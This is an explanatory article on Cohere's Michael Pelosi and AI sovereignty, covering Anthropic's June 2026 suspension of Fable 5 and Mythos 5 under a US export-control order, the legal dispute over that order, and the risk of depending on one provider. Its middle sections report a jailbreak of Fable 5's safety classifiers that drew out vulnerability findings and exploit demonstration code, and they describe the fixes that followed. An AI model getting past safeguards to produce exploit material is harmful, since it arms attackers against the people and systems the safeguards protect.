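# Cohere's Michael Pelosi on the Anthropic suspension and the risk of relying on one AI provider

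## What did Michael Pelosi say about the Anthropic suspension?

In September 2026 Michael Pelosi, who runs the Canadian business of the AI company Cohere, told a festival audience in Toronto that an organisation controls its AI only if nobody else can turn it off. He had a recent example in Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. Anthropic suspended general access to two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June to 1 July 2026 after an export-control order from the US government (a legal limit on supplying technology to foreign places or people). Customers who had built work on those products lost access for almost three weeks.

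Pelosi was speaking on a panel titled "Open Models, Open Future" at the Nrth Festival, a technology event held from 22 to 24 September. The festival was called Elevate until its opening night. Riehl (2026) reported in *Elevate transforms into Nrth Festival in opening-night rebrand* that the organisers expected more than 10,000 people and that sovereignty was a theme in every part of the programme. AI sovereignty here means an organisation's or country's control over the AI systems it relies on, though speakers differ on how much control that requires.

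Pelosi was interviewed by Seher Shafiq, global community lead at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla has its own campaign on the subject. Its president, Mark Surman, said in a statement earlier in the year that the choice was between taking back control and continuing to "rent from a few big global corporations" (Mozilla, 2026). So neither Shafiq nor Pelosi had much professional reason to defend renting.

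As Cohere's country manager for Canada, Pelosi sells an alternative to Anthropic's models. According to Ivey Business School's speaker profile, *Michael Pelosi*, he leads all the company's enterprise and commercial partnerships there, with a focus on regulated industries such as finance, energy and telecommunications. He previously worked at Google. Cohere sells language models to businesses and public bodies, along with software for using them, such as the workplace platform North and the search product Compass. Customers can run the models on their own premises or in an isolated part of a cloud company's computers, according to the product list on Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*.

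Nearly everything public about the panel comes from one article. Dunham (2026), in *The case for keeping your AI options open*, covered it on 25 September for HRD America, a trade publication for human resources managers. No recording, transcript or second account appears to be public. (A session with the same main title took place at SXSW London on 2 June, but SXSW London's *Open Models, Open Future* (2026) lists other speakers, and it came ten days before the suspension.)

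### How a company comes to depend on someone else's model

Suppose a candidate uploads a CV to a company's recruiting assistant. The company's software adds an instruction, such as to compare the CV with the job description, and sends both over the internet to an AI model. A few seconds later, a summary appears in a recruiter's queue.

The company owns or licenses the recruiting software, but it has never had the model. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. This model is hosted, meaning its weights are on computers controlled by the provider (the company that supplies access) or the provider's cloud partner. If the provider withdraws the model, the recruiting software keeps sending requests but gets nothing useful back.

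How much this hurts a company depends on whether its staff can take the work back. If recruiters can read CVs themselves for a few weeks, it is a nuisance. If the company has since halved its recruiting team and receives four hundred applications a week, hiring more or less stops. Single-provider dependence refers to the second case, in which important work stops when one provider's service stops. One company may be in this position while another with the same contract for the same model is not.

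Providers also differ in whether they publish their models' weights. A model is called open-weight if they do and closed if they don't. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* covers an open letter on the subject that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared in July 2026. The letter defines open-weight models as language models that anyone can freely download, inspect, modify and run on infrastructure of their choice. In practice, a licence may restrict some uses. Cohere signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

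It is easy to hear "closed" as "hosted" and "open" as "under my control", but these are separate matters. Whether a model is open or closed settles who may hold the weights. Whether it is hosted settles whose computers do the work. A provider can install a closed model on a customer's own machines, which is one form of private deployment: running a model on computers that the customer owns or controls. And plenty of companies reach an open-weight model through somebody else's servers, because they don't want to run their own. For the recruiting assistant the combinations work out like this:

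| Model behind the assistant | Where it runs | If the supplier withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, hosted | Provider's or cloud partner's computers | The assistant stops |
| Open-weight, hosted | A hosting company's computers | The assistant stops until the company finds another host or runs the model itself |
| Closed, private deployment | Computers the company controls | The assistant keeps working, as far as the licence and the installed software allow |
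| Open-weight, private deployment | Computers the company controls | The assistant keeps working |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 belonged in the top row. Even in the bottom row, a company depends on chip suppliers, and *Sovereign AI* (2026), a study by the Canadian bank RBC, puts Nvidia's share of the market for advanced AI chips at about 80–90%. Losing access to new chips would keep the company from adding machines, but it usually wouldn't stop the ones already running.

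### The argument from the off switch

Pelosi said that AI sovereignty for a business means "control and ownership", with access to the off switch for "you alone, your organization, your government entity".

Petri's *Growing Dependence on External Platforms Fuels Interest in Sovereign AI* reports that many business leaders struggle to say what sovereign AI is, according to a survey the research firm IDC ran for Cohere. Pelosi's short definition has some value here because it gives them something to check. If anyone outside the company could stop the recruiting assistant tonight, the company doesn't meet the definition.

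The test is also very demanding, because every hosted model fails it, whichever country the provider comes from. Read literally, even private deployment fails, since a Canadian company running a model on its own premises is still subject to Canadian courts and regulators, though Pelosi presumably did not mean that. He took a less strict position at another session of the same festival. Potter (2026), in *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question*, reported that he and Microsoft's John Weigelt said Canada needs to decide which parts of AI it must control, and need not build everything at home. The two positions are consistent if the off switch is the standard for the parts a country or company has decided it cannot do without, and a weaker standard is enough for the rest. For a company with a limited budget, most of the problem is deciding which parts need the stricter standard,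 and Pelosi does not specify this in his published remarks.

Pelosi's test was already company policy. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had set out a longer version in Fortune (2026) during the first week of the suspension. Gomez asked for control over the model, including how and when it is updated; control over data, which local storage does not secure by itself; and the ability to keep running if a third party cuts off its service. Pelosi's off switch refers to this last condition. Gomez argued that where a provider keeps practical control, "no amount of local hosting delivers sovereignty".

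Nick Frosst, a Cohere co-founder, had made this argument even earlier, in a podcast interview that Soltys recorded before the news about Anthropic broke. In the interview, which Soltys (2026) introduced on 17 June in *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*, Frosst said that technology from a single country that occasionally shuts off access is "not a foundation you can build on". Cohere therefore already had the argument, and products to go with it, before the June suspension gave it an example. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and a prediction made before the event arguably deserves more credit than one made after it. But it does mean that Pelosi's remarks in September were not an independent reading of what happened.

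### The house and the three or four professionals

Pelosi next drew a comparison with home renovation. Most people who need a new kitchen hire a professional, which seems sensible. He then described an imaginary world in which "you could never do it yourself" and only "three or four professionals" existed, who told you how the house would be built and when.

The story is about bargaining power. A homeowner who can't do the work or find someone else to do it has to take what the builders offer. Similarly, the customer with the recruiting assistant has to adapt when the provider retires an old model, changes how a current one behaves or moves a release date, as well as when it suddenly shuts off access.

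Pelosi is about right on the number of builders. According to RBC's study, three US firms account for roughly 88% of enterprise use of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build tools like the recruiting assistant. The weaker part of his comparison is "never". RBC's percentage measures what companies use, and is little evidence of what they could use if they had to. Anyone with the hardware and staff can download an open-weight model and run it, which is this field's closest equivalent to doing your own renovation. The result may be worse and cost more, which is a real objection, but these companies still have a choice, partly because of Cohere's own open releases.

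Pelosi then said that the dependence he was describing had hardly started. "We are not really using AI yet," he told the audience, adding that large enterprises, governments and smaller firms "are just scratching the surface". He granted that personal use of tools such as ChatGPT is high, but he thought heavy production work that runs on a company's real operational data was only beginning to grow.

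Pelosi gave no figures for this claim, at least in print, and because his job is to sell AI to large companies, he will tend to see the ones that haven't bought much yet. If he is right, a warning is more useful now than it would be in three years, because a company that has not yet built one provider's model into its hiring, payroll and customer service can still easily choose a different arrangement. But it would also mean that the June suspension did limited damage to most large organisations, because they did not yet rely on AI for much of their work.

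Finally, he said Cohere uses both open and closed models. Closed models suit teams that "don't want to have to think about the indemnity issues". An indemnity is a supplier's promise to cover the customer's losses if, for instance, somebody sues over what the model produced. Open models let people experiment and fine-tune, which means training the model further on their own examples.

Dunham presents this as Pelosi's answer to the danger of depending on one provider, but the quotation doesn't really support that. Pelosi's reasons are legal protection and the freedom to adapt a model, neither of which keeps work going when a model becomes unavailable. Having both open and closed models also doesn't necessarily mean having two suppliers. If the recruiting assistant can switch between an open model and a closed one, but both run on the same provider's servers, a failure there still stops it.

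### What the reporter added

Pelosi does not mention Anthropic, Fable 5, Mythos 5 or the US government in any of the published quotations. Dunham writes that Pelosi pointed to the suspension while explaining what sovereignty means for businesses. There is little reason to doubt this, since Cohere's leaders had been connecting the suspension to sovereignty since June and it would have been odd for him to leave it out. But Dunham's paraphrase is the only source for how heavily Pelosi relied on the example and what exactly he thought it proved. The phrase about a risk that enterprises "haven't fully priced in" is also Dunham's wording.

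The advice to human resources departments also comes from Dunham. According to the article, HR staff seldom choose the model behind a recruiting tool, but they deal with the consequences when it stops working, such as a stalled hiring pipeline or the loss of a coaching tool for managers in the middle of a review cycle. Dunham suggests that they not default to the biggest model on the market. This is reasonable advice, though the provider of a smaller hosted model can also cut off access.

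More importantly, HRD America summarised Pelosi's message as a warning to companies "leaning on one AI provider", whereas his quoted words are about a market with three or four suppliers and about someone other than the customer being able to switch the model off. These problems call for different remedies. A company worried about relying on one provider can sign up with a second and keep its recruiting assistant ready to use either. By Pelosi's test, that company has gained nothing in principle, since it now depends on two models that others can switch off. To satisfy him, it would have to move the model onto computers it controls, which is what Cohere sells.

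Dunham's article incorrectly says that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the two models for every customer in the world. The order required Anthropic to suspend access only for foreign nationals, as University of Georgia's *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever* explains. Soltys also describes a ban on foreign access, after which Anthropic removed the models for everyone. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*, also reports that Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply.

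Dunham's statement that the off switch belonged to the Commerce Department leaves out Anthropic's part. The government gave an order about some users, and Anthropic, in carrying it out, turned off the models for the rest too. An American firm whose recruiters were all US citizens fell outside the order and still lost its assistant. This is, if anything, a better example of Pelosi's general point than the one in the article, because the customer had no say in either decision. It fits less well with Frosst's version, in which the trouble is technology from a foreign country, because Anthropic's American customers also lost access in June.

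## Why did Anthropic switch off two models for every customer?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, the only people the government's order covered. The order reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, and both models were offline by 10 pm.

Both sides accept this much, but they disagree about whether the models were dangerous and whether Anthropic had turned down a chance to avoid the order.

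### Three days on the market

Anthropic had released the two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced Fable 5 that day for all of its customers. It described Mythos 5 as the same model without the safety classifiers, for a small group who already had an earlier version. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks whatever looks harmful.

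Anthropic made two versions because the model is very good at finding vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let an attacker break in, and this ability is useful to criminals as well as security teams. Anthropic had therefore shared the earlier Mythos model only with selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Fable 5 let everyone else use the model for other work, such as coding, legal and financial tasks.

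Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set Fable 5's to block many requests that were probably harmless and pass them to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic said in its 30 June statement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that it made this "safety margin" much larger than at any earlier launch. Its defence is that the people who got past the safeguards only got answers to requests within this margin.

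Anthropic says that US and British government testers and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. The same report describes a quarrel over Glasswing. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that they suspected of links to China. If this is right, trust was already low when the trouble with Fable 5 began.

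### A phone call and a ninety-minute deadline

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Amazon had a commercial interest in Fable 5's success, because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak to Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy raised it on a call about something else, and that the officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) also mentions Politico's different account, in which the government had asked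 Amazon for its opinion of the model.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later played down the call. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). The call could still have prompted the evaluation. But only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation and the order, so officials either assessed this jailbreak very quickly or relied on concerns they already had.

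On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source on Anthropic's side told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

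Lutnick said he feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic complained the same evening that the letter contained no specific details. So the company knew what kind of harm the government feared, but had to work out for itself which flaw had caused the alarm.

### From foreign nationals to everyone

Anthropic could not comply with the export order just by blocking users abroad. Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access to a model counts as an export even if that person is in Chicago. Lawyers dispute whether the law reaches this far, as the next section discusses. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom presumably worked on the models.

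To obey the order and still serve Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality. It said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This is plausible, because people can sign up for a chatbot with an email address and a payment card, neither of which shows citizenship. Checking the nationality of people who use the models through a business is even harder. When the recruiting assistant from the previous section sends a CV to the model, the request comes from the company's software and may not show whether the recruiter is American or Canadian.

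The order also took effect immediately. With a month's notice, Anthropic could perhaps have asked business customers to certify who their users were, or checked individuals' passports. But unless it shut the models down that evening, it would probably have broken the order again with every few requests it answered.

The way Mythos 5 later came back supports Anthropic's explanation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed access for a list of named organisations "and their foreign national employees". Anthropic no longer had to know who at these organisations was a foreigner, and it began restoring their access straight away. The shutdown was still Anthropic's decision, and one could suspect the company of wanting to anger American customers too, to put more pressure on Washington, but nothing public suggests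 such a motive.

Customers had very little warning. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's notice of the suspension, stamped 12:50 am on 13 June, or 8:50 pm Eastern on the 12th if the stamp is in Universal Time. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) still had access at 9:01 pm. He ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and he logged the first failure at 9:59 pm. Anyone watching the status page had about an hour's warning, but few people would have been watching it on a Friday night.

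Customers who bought access through a cloud company lost it too. Amazon told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. Willison's request failed, and the error message he received included an instruction to use Opus 4.8 instead. Before the shutdown, Fable 5's safeguards had passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, but now the customer's own software had to make the switch. A recruiting assistant with only "Fable 5" written into its code would have stopped working, even though the same account gave access to another model that could probably summarise CVs well. Because the June suspension removed two models rather than a whole provider, it is weaker evidence about the danger of losing a provider than some commentators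 imply.

### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's side in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or take the model down, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

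Unnamed officials were harsher. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had failed to take the concerns seriously and had claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that the first call included only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, without details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

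The two accounts are largely compatible. In both, the government asked for the model's withdrawal, and both imply that Anthropic didn't agree in time. Anthropic's side denies refusing a fix. The fix that eventually satisfied the government was a new classifier, which came more than two weeks later. Nobody could have trained and tested it in 90 minutes, so on Friday afternoon "fix it or take it down" meant, in practice, "take it down". Amodei argued instead that the jailbreak was narrow. It is therefore fair for Sacks to call this a refusal and for Anthropic to say that it never refused to fix the flaw.

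How long the argument lasted is less clear. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation, that the order was a last resort, and that Bessent had told Amodei directly he was making a bad decision. Both accounts could be true, since the 90 minutes may describe only the final deadline. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the order, said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

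Sacks also denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier clashes with the government, including one with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Outsiders have no good way to check this. Even if he is right about the motive, the bad relationship can't have helped when the two sides had one afternoon to settle a technical question.

### How much did the jailbreak unlock?

On the night of the order, Anthropic responded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor, simple and previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

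By 30 June Anthropic had test results to support this. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of demonstration code. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep these particular abilities from attackers, who could still have used Opus 4.8.

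Officials described something much worse. According to Fox Business, they said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Amazon could presumably help settle this factual dispute, but it says it doesn't share the details of its discussions with governments.

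Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence. It named the models it tested, so somebody with Amazon's report could check its claim, while the officials' claims are general and mostly anonymous. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and when a member of Congress asked Kessler who had assessed the risk, he cited CAISI. Its praise for the old safeguards is therefore awkward for the government, although the public knows of it through Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking for an end to the restrictions. This is weaker evidence because they signed it only two days after the order and may not have seen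 Amazon's findings.

There are reasons to be cautious about the comparison, though. Anthropic ran it itself, with a great deal of money at stake. It also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, so it cannot rule out that someone with more time would have extended the method, which is the possibility a security official has to worry about. Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

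The two sides also disagreed more generally about how safe a public model has to be. Anthropic believes that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and said so when it launched Fable 5. It warned that if a narrow bypass were enough for a recall, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The administration said it wasn't applying the standard to everybody. An official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. This answers Anthropic's warning only if the jailbreak really did give access to Mythos capabilities that the other models lacked, which is disputed.

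### Back in stages

Anthropic technical staff went to Washington the weekend after the order. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan, but on 18 June Politico reported that a deal was being worked out. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick during the later negotiations. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Amodei's hands-off role helped reduce friction.

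*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Lutnick's letter of 26 June released Mythos 5 first, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government was choosing who could have it, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services. It promised to return the model to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was available again on Amazon's cloud on 1 July, and it returned to the other two soon after.

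News reports differ on how long the episode lasted. Bove wrote "two weeks", Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that the government lifted the order after 19 days, and a later article in Tom's Hardware described an 18-day standoff. The figures differ partly because they measure different periods.

| What was off or in force | Ended | Length from 12 June |
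|---|---|---|
| The export controls | 30 June | 18 days |
| Fable 5, for all customers | 1 July | Just under 19 days |
| Mythos 5, for the approved US organisations | Between 26 and 30 June | 14 to 18 days |
| Mythos 5, for other Glasswing partners | 1 July or later | At least 18 days |

"Almost three weeks" is therefore right for an ordinary customer. "Two weeks" fits only the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back, and Infosecurity Magazine's 19 days to 30 June is correct only if you count both the first and last days. The last row has no firm date because, although the controls were gone by 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government that day to widen access to the remaining domestic and foreign partners.

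According to one report, Fable 5 returned much earlier, while the order was still in force. TechSpot wrote in an article about a lawsuit by Legion, a Californian legal software company, that Anthropic had already restored the model with nationality-based controls. If true, this would undermine the explanation for the shutdown, since it would mean Anthropic could sort its users by nationality after all.

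The story of an early return is almost certainly false. Anthropic's own account doesn't mention one, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Another website, Tech Jacks Solutions, withdrew a similar story on 22 June and noted in its correction, *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026), that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended. TechSpot also reported that Fable 5 had been available for only three days that month, which is hard to reconcile with an early return. The rumour may have started with Anthropic's new age checks, which, Gizmodo reported, some people thought the company could use to keep track of its users after the order.

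### The terms of the return

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique Amazon's researchers had used. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. This would rarely affect a recruiting assistant, but it might affect the engineers who maintain it. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce these false alarms.

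Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the testers can try to break both before a general release. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded a commitment to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity.

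Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and government testers had tried Fable 5 before its launch. That testing did not prevent the June order, partly because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a company or a government should act. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Going by Anthropic's description, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure. The government has not said it would be bound by such a score.

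Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic at least partly controls whether it meets its commitments, but a change in circumstances could cover almost anything, including the discovery of another jailbreak, and Anthropic expects people to find more.

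## What legal power lay behind the order, and can it be used again?

Lutnick issued the order under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and he could probably issue another at any time. Lawyers seriously doubt that the act covers people who merely use a model over the internet. But no court appears to have ruled on this, and neither Congress nor the Commerce Department seems to have settled it since.

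### How one letter can stop a product

The 2018 act gives the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export-control statutes, it has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes. The Commerce Department applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler runs, administers them.

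BIS usually controls a product by publishing a rule that describes it and lists the destinations for which exporters need a licence. This is slow, and the public often gets a chance to comment. The regulations also allow a faster route, the "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. BIS sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

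In the chip cases, the letters typically required a manufacturer to get a licence to supply certain Chinese companies, but it could carry on selling to everyone else. Anthropic received the same kind of letter, but it covered every foreign person in the world.

The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Its rationale is that an engineer who learns how something works in California can take that knowledge home. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

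For most products the rule affects only some nationalities. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to share something with a foreign employee only if it would need one to send it to that employee's home country. A Canadian engineer can therefore see a good deal that a Chinese colleague can't. But Lutnick required a licence for every destination, so Anthropic needed one to serve a Canadian in Chicago, just as it did to serve a Chinese officer in Beijing.

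### Which provisions did Lutnick cite?

In the first few days, outsiders had to guess which legal power the order relied on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed to one that BIS had regularly used in its letters about chips, the power to stop exports that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. Others suggested the act's provisions on emerging technology.

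Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which settled what legal power lay behind the order. According to both Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two provisions. Neither is the one about weapons of mass destruction.

One power is section 744.22(b) of the regulations. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users, or in military-intelligence work, in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which is part of the 2018 act and allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this second power before, the Miami Herald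 reported.

Neither provision fits the order very well. The rule on military intelligence concerns a limited set of countries, whereas the order also covered citizens of Canada, Britain and Japan. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce could reply that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Toronto. That is a sensible practical point, but it would apply to almost anything people can buy online, and it would make the regulation's list of countries nearly meaningless.

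The emerging-technology provision has a different problem because Congress attached a procedure to it. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explained soon after the act passed that it effectively requires BIS to lead several agencies in identifying the technologies that need controls. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the letter arrived.

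It is also unclear how a model counts as "technology". The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, such as a blueprint for a chip. Lutnick doesn't identify in his letter what Fable 5 is necessary for. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

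### Is using a hosted model an export?

Suppose a recruiter in Toronto uses the recruiting assistant from the first section to summarise a CV. Fable 5 writes the summary on a server in the United States, and its weights never leave that server. Has Anthropic exported anything to Canada?

Rozenshtein (2026), who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. He distinguished three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model.

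A control on the weights is the easiest to defend, because the weights are the technology itself. But it wouldn't have affected the recruiter in Toronto, who never receives the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these might include the researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

The recruiter does receive outputs. If Fable 5 wrote code for breaking into a computer network, that code might be information necessary to develop or use hacking tools that the regulations already cover. This argument doesn't require the weights to move, because the output reaches the customer. But it covers only dangerous outputs, and a summary of an accountant's CV isn't one. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter names the two models and doesn't mention individual outputs.

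That leaves access, which is what the order restricted. In Rozenshtein's view, the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so nobody abroad could safely have any answers. The legal case would then depend partly on how serious the jailbreak was, and the public evidence on that question favors Anthropic. Commerce would also need to show that remote use is an export.

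BIS's own past advice makes this difficult. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took a narrow view of what counts as an export in cloud computing. In the 2014 opinion, it concluded that "there is no export of software" when customers use a program on the supplier's computers without downloading it. Latham & Watkins credit this opinion with letting the online software industry grow without having to treat every customer interaction as a possible export. All three opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote about the letter in June.

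The opinions don't bind BIS permanently. Each one answered a particular company's question, and nobody in 2014 was asking about a program that could find security holes by itself. An agency can also change its position, though courts usually expect it to explain why. Lutnick's letter came with no public explanation.

Commerce's best argument probably rests on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. If a rival can use enough answers to reproduce much of what a model can do, then selling access to the model gradually transfers the technology.

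Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn a chatbot's answers into a release of technology, because the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't do so for ordinary software. Programmers write software in readable source code, but computers run it as object code, which people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code.

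This is a good argument about foreigners inside the United States but a weaker one about the recruiter in Toronto, because sending object code abroad does count as an export. Distillation may be a more practical threat than reverse engineering, if Anthropic is right about how often its competitors attempt it. But that threat would justify limits on customers who send millions of suspicious queries much more easily than a ban on someone who checks forty CVs a day.

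Anthropic might also have relied on an exception in the regulations for software that is already widely available, which Harvard Law Review considers a plausible argument. But it is hard to reconcile with the main objection, because a lawyer would have to argue both that customers never receive the model and that Anthropic has already distributed it widely. The exception seems to fit an open-weight model that anyone can download much better.

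Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and the government's position on the weights is fairly secure. But its legal authority is weakest over access by ordinary customers, where the critics have the stronger case on the whole. Most of the people who lost Fable 5 had only this kind of access.

### The bill the House had already passed

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences when foreigners use controlled American items over a network.

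The bill's sponsors were thinking about the most advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent them in a data centre elsewhere and use them over the internet. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Ron Wyden, said that in this situation BIS "has no authority to require a license". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, described the gap in nearly the same words on 25 June, while Lutnick's order was in force.

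If BIS needs a new law to regulate a Chinese company's use of an American chip over the internet, it is hard to see how the agency could already regulate a Canadian's use of an American model. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover remote access.

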